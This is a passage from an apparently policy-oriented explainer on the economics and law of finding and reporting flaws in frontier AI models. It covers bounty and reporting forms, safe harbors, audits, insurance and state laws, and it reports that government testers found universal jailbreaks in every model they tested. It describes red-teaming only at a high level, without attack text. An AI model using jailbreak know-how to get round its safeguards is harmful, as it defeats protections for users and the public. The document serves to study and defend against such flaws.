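The FLARE-AI project, whose definition of a flaw appears at the start, studied what happens when a finder does decide to report. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including the developers that receive reports and researchers who file them. They identified five problems:

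- **Finding the right form.** Many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, or which channel was the right one. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports.
- **Scope.** Each system covers different flaws and classifies them differently. Google, for example, defines four kinds of prompt attack but accepts only three in its bounty program.
- **Missing details.** Forms range from seven fields to 53. Developers need to know the version of the model and how the finder reached it, but most forms ask only for the model's name.
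- **Sharing.** The researchers found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.
- **Illegal material.** Merely possessing some evidence, such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, can be a crime, and few systems tell finders what to do about it.

The reporting burden grows when many models share a flaw. A finder who reports one to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI's bounty program, and to the coordinating bodies CERT and MITRE, must complete five forms with at least 45 required fields in total. She may reasonably stop after the first form. Longpre and colleagues think competition then discourages the developer that receives the report from sharing it, which leaves the other models vulnerable.

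The study is good evidence about forms and experts' frustrations, but weaker evidence about how many flaws go unreported, which nobody can count directly. Developers might share some reports privately, which a survey of published policies wouldn't detect. The experts came mainly from North America and Europe.

The project built a single form to replace the many existing ones. It has six required fields, and someone who finds a flaw can send the completed form to dozens of developers, databases and public agencies at once. The researchers tested prototypes with people who had already found real flaws, then fixed the problems these testers had. They have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or quicker repairs.

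### Safe harbor

The cheapest remedy is to stop penalizing people who look for flaws without pay. A safe harbor is a promise not to sue, ban or prosecute researchers who test a system in good faith under stated rules. The 2024 proposal was for developers to offer both a legal safe harbor, which protects against lawsuits, and a technical one, which protects against account suspensions.

HackerOne introduced standard wording for such a promise on January 20, 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026). A company that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* treats good-faith research on its own AI systems as authorized, sets aside conflicting terms of service to a limited extent, and agrees not to sue or report the researcher. The promise covers only systems the company owns or controls, and only research reported to it while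 the program is active, and it can't bind other companies or prosecutors.

US law only partly protects researchers. In 2022, according to CyberScoop, the Justice Department announced that it would no longer seek charges for good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law. The policy guides prosecutors, but researchers can't enforce it in court, and it doesn't stop companies from suing them.

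Copyright law is a second source of risk, because the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. An exemption covers good-faith security research, but in October 2024 the Copyright Office refused to add one for research on the trustworthiness of AI (IPWatchdog, *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024). A Commerce Department agency had supported the proposed exemption. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, the head of the Copyright Office attributed the researchers' difficulties to companies' control over their own platforms, not to the ban on bypassing locks.

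That reasoning helped researchers in one way. Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that the office did not consider common red-teaming techniques to violate the ban in the first place. Other techniques may still violate it, particularly when used for purposes other than security. The reasoning also implies that a copyright exemption would have done little about account bans, which developers still control.

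The U.S. Copyright Office (2026) reopened the question in June, when it began its next three-yearly review, and issued a notice of proposed rulemaking on October 28. The states have done less for researchers. By disclose.io's count in August, seven states had considered ten bills on frontier AI. Four had become law, and none of the ten contained a safe harbor for good-faith security research. Connecticut's law comes closest because it defines a cyberattack as unauthorized access, which excludes tests the system's owner has approved. Draft guidance from NIST, the federal standards agency, recommends that developers offer a safe harbor, but it is voluntary.

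A safe harbor mainly takes up developers' staff time, since they have to sort more reports and decide who acted in good faith. Opponents object that attackers will pose as researchers, and according to the same NIST draft, a developer often can't tell the two apart without more context. Requiring researchers to register would help, but it would also exclude those who have no institution to vouch for them. A developer that offers no protection can still free-ride, because researchers will work on the models of companies that welcome them and the others can learn from whatever is published.

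### Sharing reports and findings

Longpre and Appel would go further than a common form by creating a Disclosure Coordination Center to receive reports, pass them to every affected company, and decide how long to wait before telling the public. Somebody would have to pay the center's staff, and each company would have to pay people to read the reports. The center might also increase the cost of reading them. GitHub had to restructure its bounty after a flood of AI-generated reports, and a form that reaches dozens of companies would let one careless person waste time at all of them.

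A central database of unrepaired flaws would be valuable to steal. FLARE-AI avoids this risk by generating each report on the finder's own computer and keeping no central copy, but a center that negotiates deadlines would need to keep records of the reports it received. A developer could also use every report and contribute none. The center could limit early warnings to companies that share their own findings, but the excluded companies' users would then be less safe.

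Developers could instead share flaws directly with one another. Dziemian and colleagues' competition gives some idea of how much they are now willing to share. The British government's AI Security Institute and several frontier developers sponsored it, with a prize pool of $40,000. Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on open ones, while the British institute and its American counterpart received all the attacks. So a developer did not automatically see an attack that had beaten a rival's closed model, even though many such attacks would have worked on its own. The two institutes could see the overlap without either rival revealing its weaknesses to the other.

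If a fuller agreement required members to share everything they found, each would have less reason to look. In the five-developer example, a sharing rule alone changes nothing, because one developer would still have to spend $3 million to save itself $1 million. The agreement works only if the other members also help pay for the search, or if each commits to a minimum amount of searching that the others can check.

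Another objection is that sharing information about flaws could breach competition law. Rivals that discuss flaws in unreleased models may reveal launch dates and product plans, or settle on a common level of safety that suits them all. They could reduce the risk by agreeing to share only the flaw, the evidence and the repair, and to do so through an independent body. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law notes that sharing information about AI flaws also lacks a clear legal safe harbor, so a cautious company lawyer may still advise against it.

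Developers should perhaps also withhold some information. Blomquist and colleagues point out that some safety work advances a model's abilities too, so the case for openness conflicts with the wish to keep dangerous abilities from spreading. A report that a model can help with a pathogen is most useful to another developer when it contains the details that would be most dangerous if misused. That developer could often manage with less, such as the type of task and a way to test for it.

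### A common fund

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that the leading companies pay into an AI Assessment Fund. Each might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At mid-2025 spending levels of $19 billion to $100 billion per company, that would have been roughly $10 million to $50 million each. Even the smallest contribution would have exceeded METR's total spending in 2024.

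An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Koivula and Tlaie want the fund to set minimum standards for experience and security, approve testing methods, and reassign assessors after a fixed period with one company. The Frontier Model Forum could provide the first money by expanding its existing AI Safety Fund, and charities could add to it. Koivula and Tlaie would address antitrust concerns by keeping the nonprofit independent and giving civil society a role in running it. To protect secrecy, they suggest secure test environments and encrypted methods of analysis that would let assessors work without taking a copy of the model.

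The fund has the same weakness as the five-way split in the example, which is that it is voluntary. A company that stayed out would save at least $10 million and could still read any findings the fund published. The formula is also uneven, because a developer that rents its computing from a cloud company may have little capital spending of its own. It could then pay much less than a rival that builds data centers, for models that are just as dangerous. Basing the contribution on all computing spending, rented or owned, would be fairer, though harder to verify.

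A fund controlled by its contributors would also tend to pay for the searches that are worth it to them as a group. This solves free-riding among developers but ignores losses to everyone else. Suppose the flaw in the example would cost each of the five developers only $0.5 million but would cost the public $10 million. The developers would lose $2.5 million in total, less than the $3 million cost of the search, so they would decline to fund it even if they cooperated perfectly.

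### Public money

Taxes are the traditional answer to that remaining gap, because they make the people a search protects pay for it whether or not they would have volunteered. In the last example, a government could get the search done by adding a little over $0.5 million to the developers' $2.5 million. But it would first have to find out how much the search was worth to the developers, and each would have a reason to understate that value.

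Governments already pay for some testing through their own institutes, and some have paid for flaw-finding exercises open to the public. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three such exercises in late 2024. In NIST's exercise, 457 people from across the United States tried to make three AI systems give harmful advice about food, invent travel plans or reveal the endings of films. The 30 highest scorers qualified for a second exercise, where teams attacked office software that four companies had volunteered. Singapore's government sponsored the third, which tested for cultural bias in nine countries and languages.

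These exercises can find flaws that a developer's own staff would miss, particularly in languages they don't speak. Smaller companies also got testing that they might not have been able to afford. But giving away a film's plot does far less public harm than the most serious flaws would, and a government can't safely invite everyone over 18 to try to get help with biological weapons from a model. Testing for those flaws requires vetted specialists, secure laboratories and access that only the developer can give.

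Opponents object that public testing subsidizes some of the world's most valuable companies. A levy on developers would address this objection but provoke a political fight. Other countries can also free-ride, since a repair prompted by a British test protects users in France. That may not matter if one country has enough at stake to pay for testing regardless, as a member of what Olson called a "privileged" group does.

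It is harder to stop developers from cutting their own searches in response. In the worked example of underprovision, the developer spent $3.2 million when $7.8 million would have been best for society. If a government supplied the missing $4.6 million, and its searching were a perfect substitute for the developer's, the developer would spend nothing, because another dollar of searching would then save it only about 50 cents. Total spending would rise to $4.6 million, not $7.8 million, and the chance of finding the flaw first would be 90% instead of 98%. Paying a fixed share of the developer's spending would avoid this, though some developers would relabel ordinary engineering as safety testing to claim the money. A government could also pay for work that developers wouldn't do at any price, such as repeating the eight-week laboratory trial with enough people to get a clear answer.

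## The view that developers should not choose their own inspectors

Subsidies and shared funds make it cheaper for developers to search for flaws, but developers may not want some findings even if they pay nothing for them. If a laboratory trial shows that a model helps novices build a virus, the developer may have to delay the release and add the safeguards its safety policy promises for dangerous models. The trial's report could later help a plaintiff prove that the company knew about the danger. A developer that foresees this has a reason to skip the trial or hire a tester who is unlikely to find anything.

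People who hold this view want someone other than the developer to decide how thoroughly a model is inspected. Some would require independent audits. Others would require developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers, who would have to pay for any harm, decide how much testing a model needs.

### Why a developer might prefer not to know

*Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) analyzes whether the law gives people a good reason to find out how dangerous their activities are. Under strict liability, whoever causes harm pays for it, however careful they were. Under negligence, they pay only if they took less care than the law requires. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) summarizes Shavell's finding that strict liability leads people to gather the socially best amount of information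 and take the right amount of care, while the outcome under negligence depends on the details of the rule, such as whether it penalizes people for failing to investigate.

An invented example shows how much those details matter. Suppose a new model has a one-in-five chance of being dangerous and is otherwise harmless. Without precautions, a dangerous model will do $100 million of harm to outsiders. Spending x million dollars on precautions reduces the expected harm from a dangerous model to $100e^(−x/2) million. A test can reveal whether the model is dangerous before the developer chooses x.

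Without the test, a developer under strict liability minimizes

x + 20e^(−x/2).

Without the test, the developer spends $4.6 million on precautions and expects to pay $2 million in damages, for a total of $6.6 million. With the test, it spends nothing on a harmless model. On a dangerous one, it spends $7.8 million on precautions and expects to pay $2 million in damages. The model is dangerous one time in five, so the developer's average cost with the test is about $2.0 million. The test is therefore worth up to $4.6 million to the developer, and the same to society, because the developer bears all the costs.

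Suppose the developer is liable only for negligence. A court could require precautions suited to the model's actual danger, whether or not the developer knew of it, or only precautions against dangers the developer knew about.

| Liability rule | Expected cost without the test | Average cost with the test | Value of the test to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $6.6 million | $2.0 million | $4.6 million |
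| Negligence, judged by the true danger | $6.6 million | $1.6 million | $5.0 million |
| Negligence, judged by known dangers | $0 | $1.6 million | −$1.6 million |

If courts judge by the true danger, the test is worth slightly more to the developer than to society, because a developer that takes the required precautions pays nothing for the harm that remains. If courts count only known dangers, the developer would pay $1.6 million to avoid learning the result. A court could remove this incentive to avoid testing by treating the failure to run a reasonable test as negligence in itself. But a judge would then have to decide which tests were reasonable for a technology that changes every few months.

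Strict liability works less well when a company can't pay for all the harm it does. If the developer in the example could pay only $10 million of the $100 million, the test's value to it would fall from $4.6 million to about $1.0 million. A bad result can also cost the developer money apart from liability. If it would force a delay that costs the developer $30 million in sales, the one-in-five chance of that delay reduces the test's value by $6 million, making it negative. Society would lose less than the developer because competitors would pick up some of those sales.

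The risk of leaks is another reason not to test. Lee's *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk* considers harm that nobody can know about until some customers have suffered it. Strict liability for such harm can make a seller test too much in secret, so that it can drop or try to fix a harmful product before the public notices. It can also make the seller test too little, because the seller fears that a whistleblower will reveal a bad result.

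### When developers must publish what they find

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, show how a law that requires developers to publish their test results can backfire. In their model, a firm can pay to learn how much harm its product does to customers. If disclosure is voluntary, the firm publishes good results and hides bad ones. Customers are suspicious of a silent firm, but they can't tell whether it is hiding a bad result or never ran a test.

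Suppose a million people might subscribe to an AI service that costs nothing to run, and the most that each would pay is spread evenly between $0 and $100. The service does each user either no harm or $40 of harm, with equal probability, and users bear the harm themselves. If they expect h dollars of harm, the developer can earn at most (100 − h)²/400 million dollars. It earns $25 million if users know the service is harmless and $9 million if they know it is harmful. If nobody has tested the service, users expect $20 of harm and the developer earns $16 million.

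With compulsory disclosure, a developer that tests earns either $25 million or $9 million. The average is $17 million, only $1 million more than it would earn without testing. With voluntary disclosure, a developer that gets bad news can keep quiet. If half of all similar developers run the test, users expect about $27 of harm from a silent one, which then earns $13.4 million. A developer that tests now has an equal chance of earning $25 million or $13.4 million, which on average is $5.8 million more than it would earn without testing. It would therefore run a $3 million test only if the law let it hide the result.

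Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Firms hide bad news when disclosure is voluntary, but they also discover and publish more good news. The choice makes no difference under strict liability, because customers know the firm will compensate them. The model covers only harm to customers. When a flaw endangers outsiders instead, a developer has more to fear from regulators, courts and the press than from its customers.

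Compulsory disclosure would not discourage testing if the government could also dictate which tests firms run. Regulators seldom know enough to choose tests well. Polinsky and Shavell cite US rules that require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one. A fixed list of AI tests would have similar gaps and go out of date faster.

### Independent audits

An auditor who can choose the tests might fill those gaps. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors use confidential information to verify developers' safety claims and judge their practices against laws, industry standards and their own policies. The contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and other organizations that might perform such audits.

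Under the proposal, auditors would examine the whole company, because an accurate report on one product can still mislead. A developer's public chatbot may be well protected while its staff use a riskier version with fewer safeguards. Or the developer may loosen a filter the week after the auditor leaves. The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

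| Level | Length and access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, questioning several versions of a model and mostly trusting the company's statements | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Several months, with partial access to a model's internals, company records and staff | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
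| AAL-3 | Several years, with full access to models and authority to examine any concern | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, with surprise inspections and checks on computer hardware | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues stress that the costs are very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

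These levels differ in how well they deal with deliberate ignorance. At AAL-1, the developer still controls most of what the auditor learns. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the developer's tests, attacks the model more extensively, and compares written policies with what staff say happens in practice. Skipping a test then protects the developer less, because the auditor may run it anyway. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an unfavorable conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason.

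Who pays the auditor is less settled. The proposal forbids fees that depend on the result, but an auditor might still go easy on a developer to win more work. In other fields, a client that supplies 10% or 15% of an audit firm's annual fees is typically considered a threat to the firm's independence. There are few frontier developers, and an auditor with only five clients paying equal fees would get 20% of its fees from each. Auditors could stay below those levels by also serving ordinary AI companies or doing other work.

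From AAL-3 upward, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit. Possible payers include insurers, funds run by regulators, large business customers and an industry levy. Brundage and colleagues don't choose among them because they found little evidence about which works best. They also propose a nonprofit body to oversee the auditors, with the power to revoke their accreditation. It would be modeled on the body that oversees the auditors of US public companies.

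There may not be enough auditors to do all this. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety evaluations of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo about 15 to 20. If a law required more audits than these people could do properly, developers would probably get quick, superficial ones. With extra training, academics could fill some of the gap. Auditors may also turn down the riskiest models, where their work would be most useful, because a lawsuit could cost them far more than they earn in fees.

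Auditors also lack a detailed, generally accepted standard to audit against. Developers' own safety policies often set a very high threshold for unacceptable risk and make vague claims about safeguards. An auditor can confirm that a company kept a vague promise without learning much about its models.

### Licensed private verifiers

Some reformers, including Hadfield and Clark in *Regulatory Markets*, propose that governments license competing private regulators. Governments would set safety outcomes, and developers would have to buy oversight from these regulators, who would answer to the government for achieving the outcomes. Supporters argue that specialists understand AI better than legislators do, and that competition would lead them to keep their methods up to date.

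Dean Ball, a policy writer, favors a voluntary version. As *Liability for misuse of models* explains, a developer that met a licensed body's standards would be protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of a model. That protection could weaken the developer's motive to search for flaws. In the earlier example, strict liability made the test worth $4.6 million to the developer. If a certificate removed that liability, the developer would have no financial reason to test beyond what the certificate required.

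Fathom, a nonprofit that has turned Ball's idea into model legislation, would make inspection compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for other harms. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* concedes that a competitive market suits voluntary inspection better. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* supports a federal bill under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would decide how much risk is acceptable, with help from other agencies and outside experts. Inspectors would then test the models as well as check whether developers had kept their commitments.

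AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, which the Institute for Law & AI republished, objects that developers would typically still select and pay the inspector. A strict inspector could lose business to a lenient one. Competition would then lower standards unless the government monitored inspectors closely enough to catch the lenient ones. To do that, the government would need much of the expertise that it was relying on private inspectors to supply.

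### Insurance

The same essay proposes compulsory liability insurance, under which insurers would stand to lose their own money if they underestimated the risk. Suppose an auditor charges $1 million to examine a model, and an insurer sells a $500 million policy on it. If both overlook a flaw that raises the chance of a full claim by one percentage point, the insurer loses $5 million on average. The auditor keeps its fee and may win more work. The developer pays for the inspection either way, through the fee or the premium, but the insurer has more reason to insist on a thorough one.

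But critics of the idea cite cases in which insurers charged too little to win customers, or encouraged policyholders to avoid liability by ticking boxes and hiding information. Undercharging is especially tempting when disasters are rare. An insurer that covers a disaster with a 2% chance of happening each year has an 82% chance of going ten years without a claim, so its managers could collect bonuses for a decade before anyone discovered that the premium was too low.

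In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) suggests a law that requires cover for catastrophic risks and encourages developers to form a specialized insurer or a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, would not let a developer satisfy the law with a "pure captive", an insurer that the developer owns and that covers only that developer's risks. A mutual could also help with flaws that several developers share. Its members would pay for one another's disasters, so each would have reason to want the others' models searched.

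However, insurance can make a company less willing to investigate its own risks. Bajtelsmit and Thistle point out that the price of insurance is based on the average danger if the buyer hasn't investigated a risk, and on the findings if they have. Suppose a model has a one-in-five chance of causing $100 million of harm, and precautions make no difference. A fair premium is $20 million if the developer doesn't test the model. If it does, it pays nothing when the model is harmless and $100 million when it is dangerous. The average is the same, but a cautious developer would prefer the certain $20 million.

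Testing is more attractive to a developer when precautions can reduce the harm, because the result helps it choose them. A large company with many shareholders may also worry less about the gamble of testing. An insurer can require testing by refusing to cover an untested model, whereas in Bajtelsmit and Thistle's model policyholders choose whether to investigate.

Insurers first need to know what to charge. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that they lack data on how often AI systems cause losses and how large those losses are. Many have responded by excluding AI from their policies. CSIS recommends licensed inspectors and a federal database of AI incidents modeled on aviation's reporting system. An article in Fortune (2026) similarly argues that independent verification would allow insurance markets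 to emerge. Insurers may therefore depend on auditors, at least at first, although data on small accidents would reveal little about a catastrophe that has never happened.

Some catastrophes would also cost more than any insurer could pay. If a policy covers $1 billion and the worst accident would do $1 trillion of harm, the insurer can lose only a thousandth of that. It has no financial reason to pay for a test that would prevent the other $999 billion of harm. The remedy then has the same weakness as strict liability for a developer that can't pay.

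CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a federal backstop like the one for nuclear accidents, with private insurance for smaller losses and public support for larger ones. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds. Investors would put money into a separate fund in return for regular payments from the developer, and would lose that money if a defined AI disaster occurred. Governments could make such bonds a condition of a developer's license. The bonds would bring in capital from outside the insurance industry, but payouts could not exceed what investors had put in.

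Trout (2024) proposed that the government insure against AI disasters. Developers of sufficiently large models would have to join the scheme and pay according to the risk they posed. Trout acknowledged that even a government could not pay for an existential catastrophe. Charging developers in advance could still discourage dangerous work if the government estimated the risk well, and the money could fund testing. But the government would have to set the price without market pressure to get it right or past claims to base it on.

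### What the law requires

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on July 6, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audit requirement begins a year later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which lawmakers could still have changed before final passage, applies the audit requirement to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and at least one model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Brundage and colleagues warn that thresholds based on computing can become outdated as developers find other ways to improve their models.

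Each developer chooses and pays its own auditor. The payment must not depend on the result, and neither company may have a financial interest in the other. The text doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether the rule would exclude a business partner such as Accenture, which is investing alongside Anthropic. The auditor must get access to all the material it reasonably needs. The developer publishes the report but may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details, and state officials see only a redacted copy.

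The audit would do little about deliberate ignorance. It would mainly check whether the developer has published a safety framework and followed it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to outside testing for catastrophic risks, but the text sets no minimum amount of testing. An auditor could therefore fault a developer only for skipping tests it had promised. Since a developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, it also has a reason to promise less. The duty to report a serious incident also depends on what the developer knows, because the 72-hour deadline starts only when the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that one occurred.

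The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation, about the price of an AAL-2 audit, and $3 million for each later one. A company that cared only about the first year's costs might skip the audit and pay the fine, but few large developers would want the publicity. A $1 million audit is also only 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company covered. Large developers also share the state's costs of administering the law.

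California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely more on developers' own reports. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that neither requires annual outside audits. The California law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both require developers to publish safety frameworks and to report serious incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a shift from transparency to verification.

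The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to requiring an outside search for flaws. Signatories must have their models independently evaluated, including after the models go on the market, unless they cannot find qualified evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that signs and complies is presumed to meet the EU's AI Act. Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026 that many developers had signed, but Meta and the Chinese companies had not.

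The US federal government has no general requirement for testing before release. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare. The order says it creates no licensing requirement, but after the export controls on Fable 5 that month, developers may doubt that they can safely refuse to take part. Under the framework, taxpayers pay for the government's testers and developers bear the cost of any delay. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, The Information reported, so outsiders can't judge how thorough the tests are.

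Legislators have made less progress with licensed inspectors. Connecticut has created a pilot program that can approve up to five organizations, whose certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it from liability. A California bill that offered developers protection from lawsuits failed this year. In July, House members from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require the largest developers to hire licensed inspectors who report to federal overseers. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

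## The view that finding more flaws is not what is lacking

Larger bounties, shared funds, audits and insurance would all lead people to find more flaws, but skeptics doubt that finding more would make anyone much safer. If a model has thousands of jailbreaks, fixing one hardly lowers the chance that an attacker will find another. Skeptics would rather spend the next dollar on checking and fixing what testers have already reported, or on limiting the damage when an attack succeeds.

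Suppose a model has 1,000 jailbreaks, and an attacker has a 1% chance of finding each one. The attacker needs only one of them.

| Jailbreaks left | Chance that the attacker finds at least one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.996% |
| 900 | 99.99% |
| 500 | 99.3% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 10 | 9.6% |

The first 500 repairs lower the attacker's chance by less than one percentage point, while the last 69 lower it by 50. In the earlier worked example, each extra dollar of searching helped less than the one before, but here searching achieves almost nothing until it is nearly complete. A developer in this position might do better with a general safeguard. If a new filter cut the chance of finding each jailbreak from 1% to 0.05%, the attacker's overall chance would fall to 39% without anyone having to identify a jailbreak.

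### Rescorla's argument about software

Rescorla (2004), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, asked whether ordinary software is like this. A researcher who finds a flaw can report it or keep quiet. If she reports it, the vendor publishes a fix, attackers learn about the flaw from the announcement, and they attack everyone who hasn't installed the fix. Call the cost of those attacks C_pub. If she keeps quiet, nothing happens unless an attacker finds the same flaw, which has probability p. The attacker then exploits it in secret, at a cost of C_priv, until someone notices and the vendor publishes a fix after all. Reporting the flaw reduces the expected losses only if

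p(C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

If the secret attacks would cost $1 million and the later ones $4 million, p has to be above 80%. Rescorla deliberately favored reporting by assuming that only attackers rediscover a flaw, although another honest researcher might too.

The probability of rediscovery depends on how many flaws there are. If researchers are using up a limited supply, reports of flaws in any one version of a program should become rarer as it ages. Rescorla looked for such a decline in 1,391 vulnerabilities from a US government database. Four widely used programs, including Windows NT 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, showed no significant decline. When Rescorla grouped the flaws by the year they entered the software, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline.

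Pooling all the data did produce a downward curve, on which half of the flaws are found in about 2.8 years (the text gives both 2.5 and about 3.5). But pooling exaggerated the decline, because a program released near the end of the study could not yet contain any old flaws.

Even if attackers eventually find every flaw, keeping quiet postpones the losses, and economists usually count a later loss as smaller than an immediate one. At a discount rate of 3% a year, reporting is worthwhile on the pooled curve only if secret attacks would raise total losses by more than 12%. At a rate of 12%, the threshold is 52%. Rescorla thought either increase unlikely, since heavy use of a flaw tends to reveal it.

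Rescorla suggested moving some effort from finding flaws to faster patching and better recovery, but admitted that the data were too poor to settle the question. The argument covered only routine reports of familiar kinds of flaw. Research into new kinds, or into finding flaws automatically, might still be worth the money.

Part of this argument does not apply well to AI. C_pub is large for ordinary software because many users are slow to install fixes. The developer of a closed AI model can change it for everyone at once without telling anyone, so C_pub may be close to zero, and then even a small chance of rediscovery justifies a report. Rescorla acknowledged that private repairs would change the calculation. Publication can still hurt users of other models with the same flaw, which is why finders and developers argue over its timing. But for a closed model, the skeptics have to rely mainly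 on the claim that there are too many flaws to use up.

### OpenBSD

Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, tested that claim on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put unusual emphasis on security. They tracked old and new code separately over 7.5 years and fifteen versions. In the latest version, 61% of the lines were "foundational", meaning that they predated the first version studied and had not changed since. Of the reported vulnerabilities, 62% had been present from the start of that period.

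The separation matters because new code brings new flaws, which can hide progress in the old code. Ozment and Schechter found strong statistical evidence that reports of foundational vulnerabilities were becoming rarer, but the decline was slow. These vulnerabilities had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years, close to the 2.8 years implied by Rescorla's pooled curve. The two studies therefore differ more on whether the decline is real than on its speed. Ozment and Schechter's larger data set also replaced an analysis in Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), which had found an earlier and faster decline in OpenBSD.

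Reports can also become rarer because researchers lose interest in old code, even though the flaws remain. If more researchers join in, the number of reports can hold steady while the flaws run out. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, examined 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla, 66 for the Apache web server and 21 for Apache Tomcat, and found no general slowdown in fixes. For Mozilla and Tomcat, the number of fixes rose and fell with the number of people making them, so it may partly reflect how many people were working.

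A longer study by Shi, Zou and colleagues, *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, supports Ozment and Schechter. It covered OpenBSD from 1998 to 2020 and the Firefox browser from 2011 to 2020. Both became less vulnerable, although newer developers did not necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors.

On balance, searching seems to use up the flaws in software that stays the same for years, but frontier models don't stay the same that long. Chang and colleagues' results suggest that a developer loses some of the benefit of its repairs when it trains a new model from scratch, but can keep its filters and collection of known attacks. When OpenAI tried previously reported cybersecurity jailbreaks on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, none produced a working exploit that met its criteria.

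### How often two people find the same flaw

If attackers rarely find the flaws that testers find, most repairs prevent nothing. Rescorla's assumption that rediscovery is rare drew objections at once. On a cryptography mailing list, Thor Lancelot Simon replied that experience had taught him "very much the opposite", and Rescorla conceded that the question was open. In a later message, which Wash (2004) quoted, Simon suggested that rediscovery depends on a "critical mass of interest", because ideas about where to look spread among researchers. Two people who have just read about the same new attack will probably try it on the same programs.

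The main estimates of how often people independently find the same flaw date from 2017. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, a research institute, studied a private collection of secret exploits and estimated that outsiders independently found about 5.7% of the underlying flaws each year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied flaws reported in popular products such as browsers and Android, and found that someone else independently discovered 15% to 20% of them within a year. The gap could exist because more people were searching the popular products, or because the owners of the secret exploits had chosen flaws that were hard to find.

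These rates are high enough to matter but too low to satisfy Rescorla's formula easily. At 20%, reporting a flaw reduces losses only if secret attacks would cause more than four times the losses of attacks after publication, and at 5.7%, more than 16 times. The chance of rediscovery also accumulates, so a flaw that outsiders have a 5.7% chance of finding each year has a 44% chance of being found within ten years, but a developer may withdraw an AI model long before then.

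The rate of rediscovery must vary enormously with how hard a jailbreak is to find. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's toolkit drew mostly on public jailbreaks and still found hundreds of universal ones for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker using the same public material would probably find many of these jailbreaks, so a developer should not leave them unfixed in the hope that nobody else finds them. If a jailbreak takes a specialist months to invent, others might not find it during the model's life, and fixing it would then prevent few attacks unless the specialist's method spread.

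### How long experts take to jailbreak a model

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has the best public record of how hard it is to find flaws. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says the institute's testers had found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested. With these jailbreaks, the models answered forbidden questions almost as accurately as similar models with no safeguards. Later tests, described in The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* and in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, had the same outcome.

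| Model | Forbidden subject | Time AISI's experts needed |
|---|---|---|
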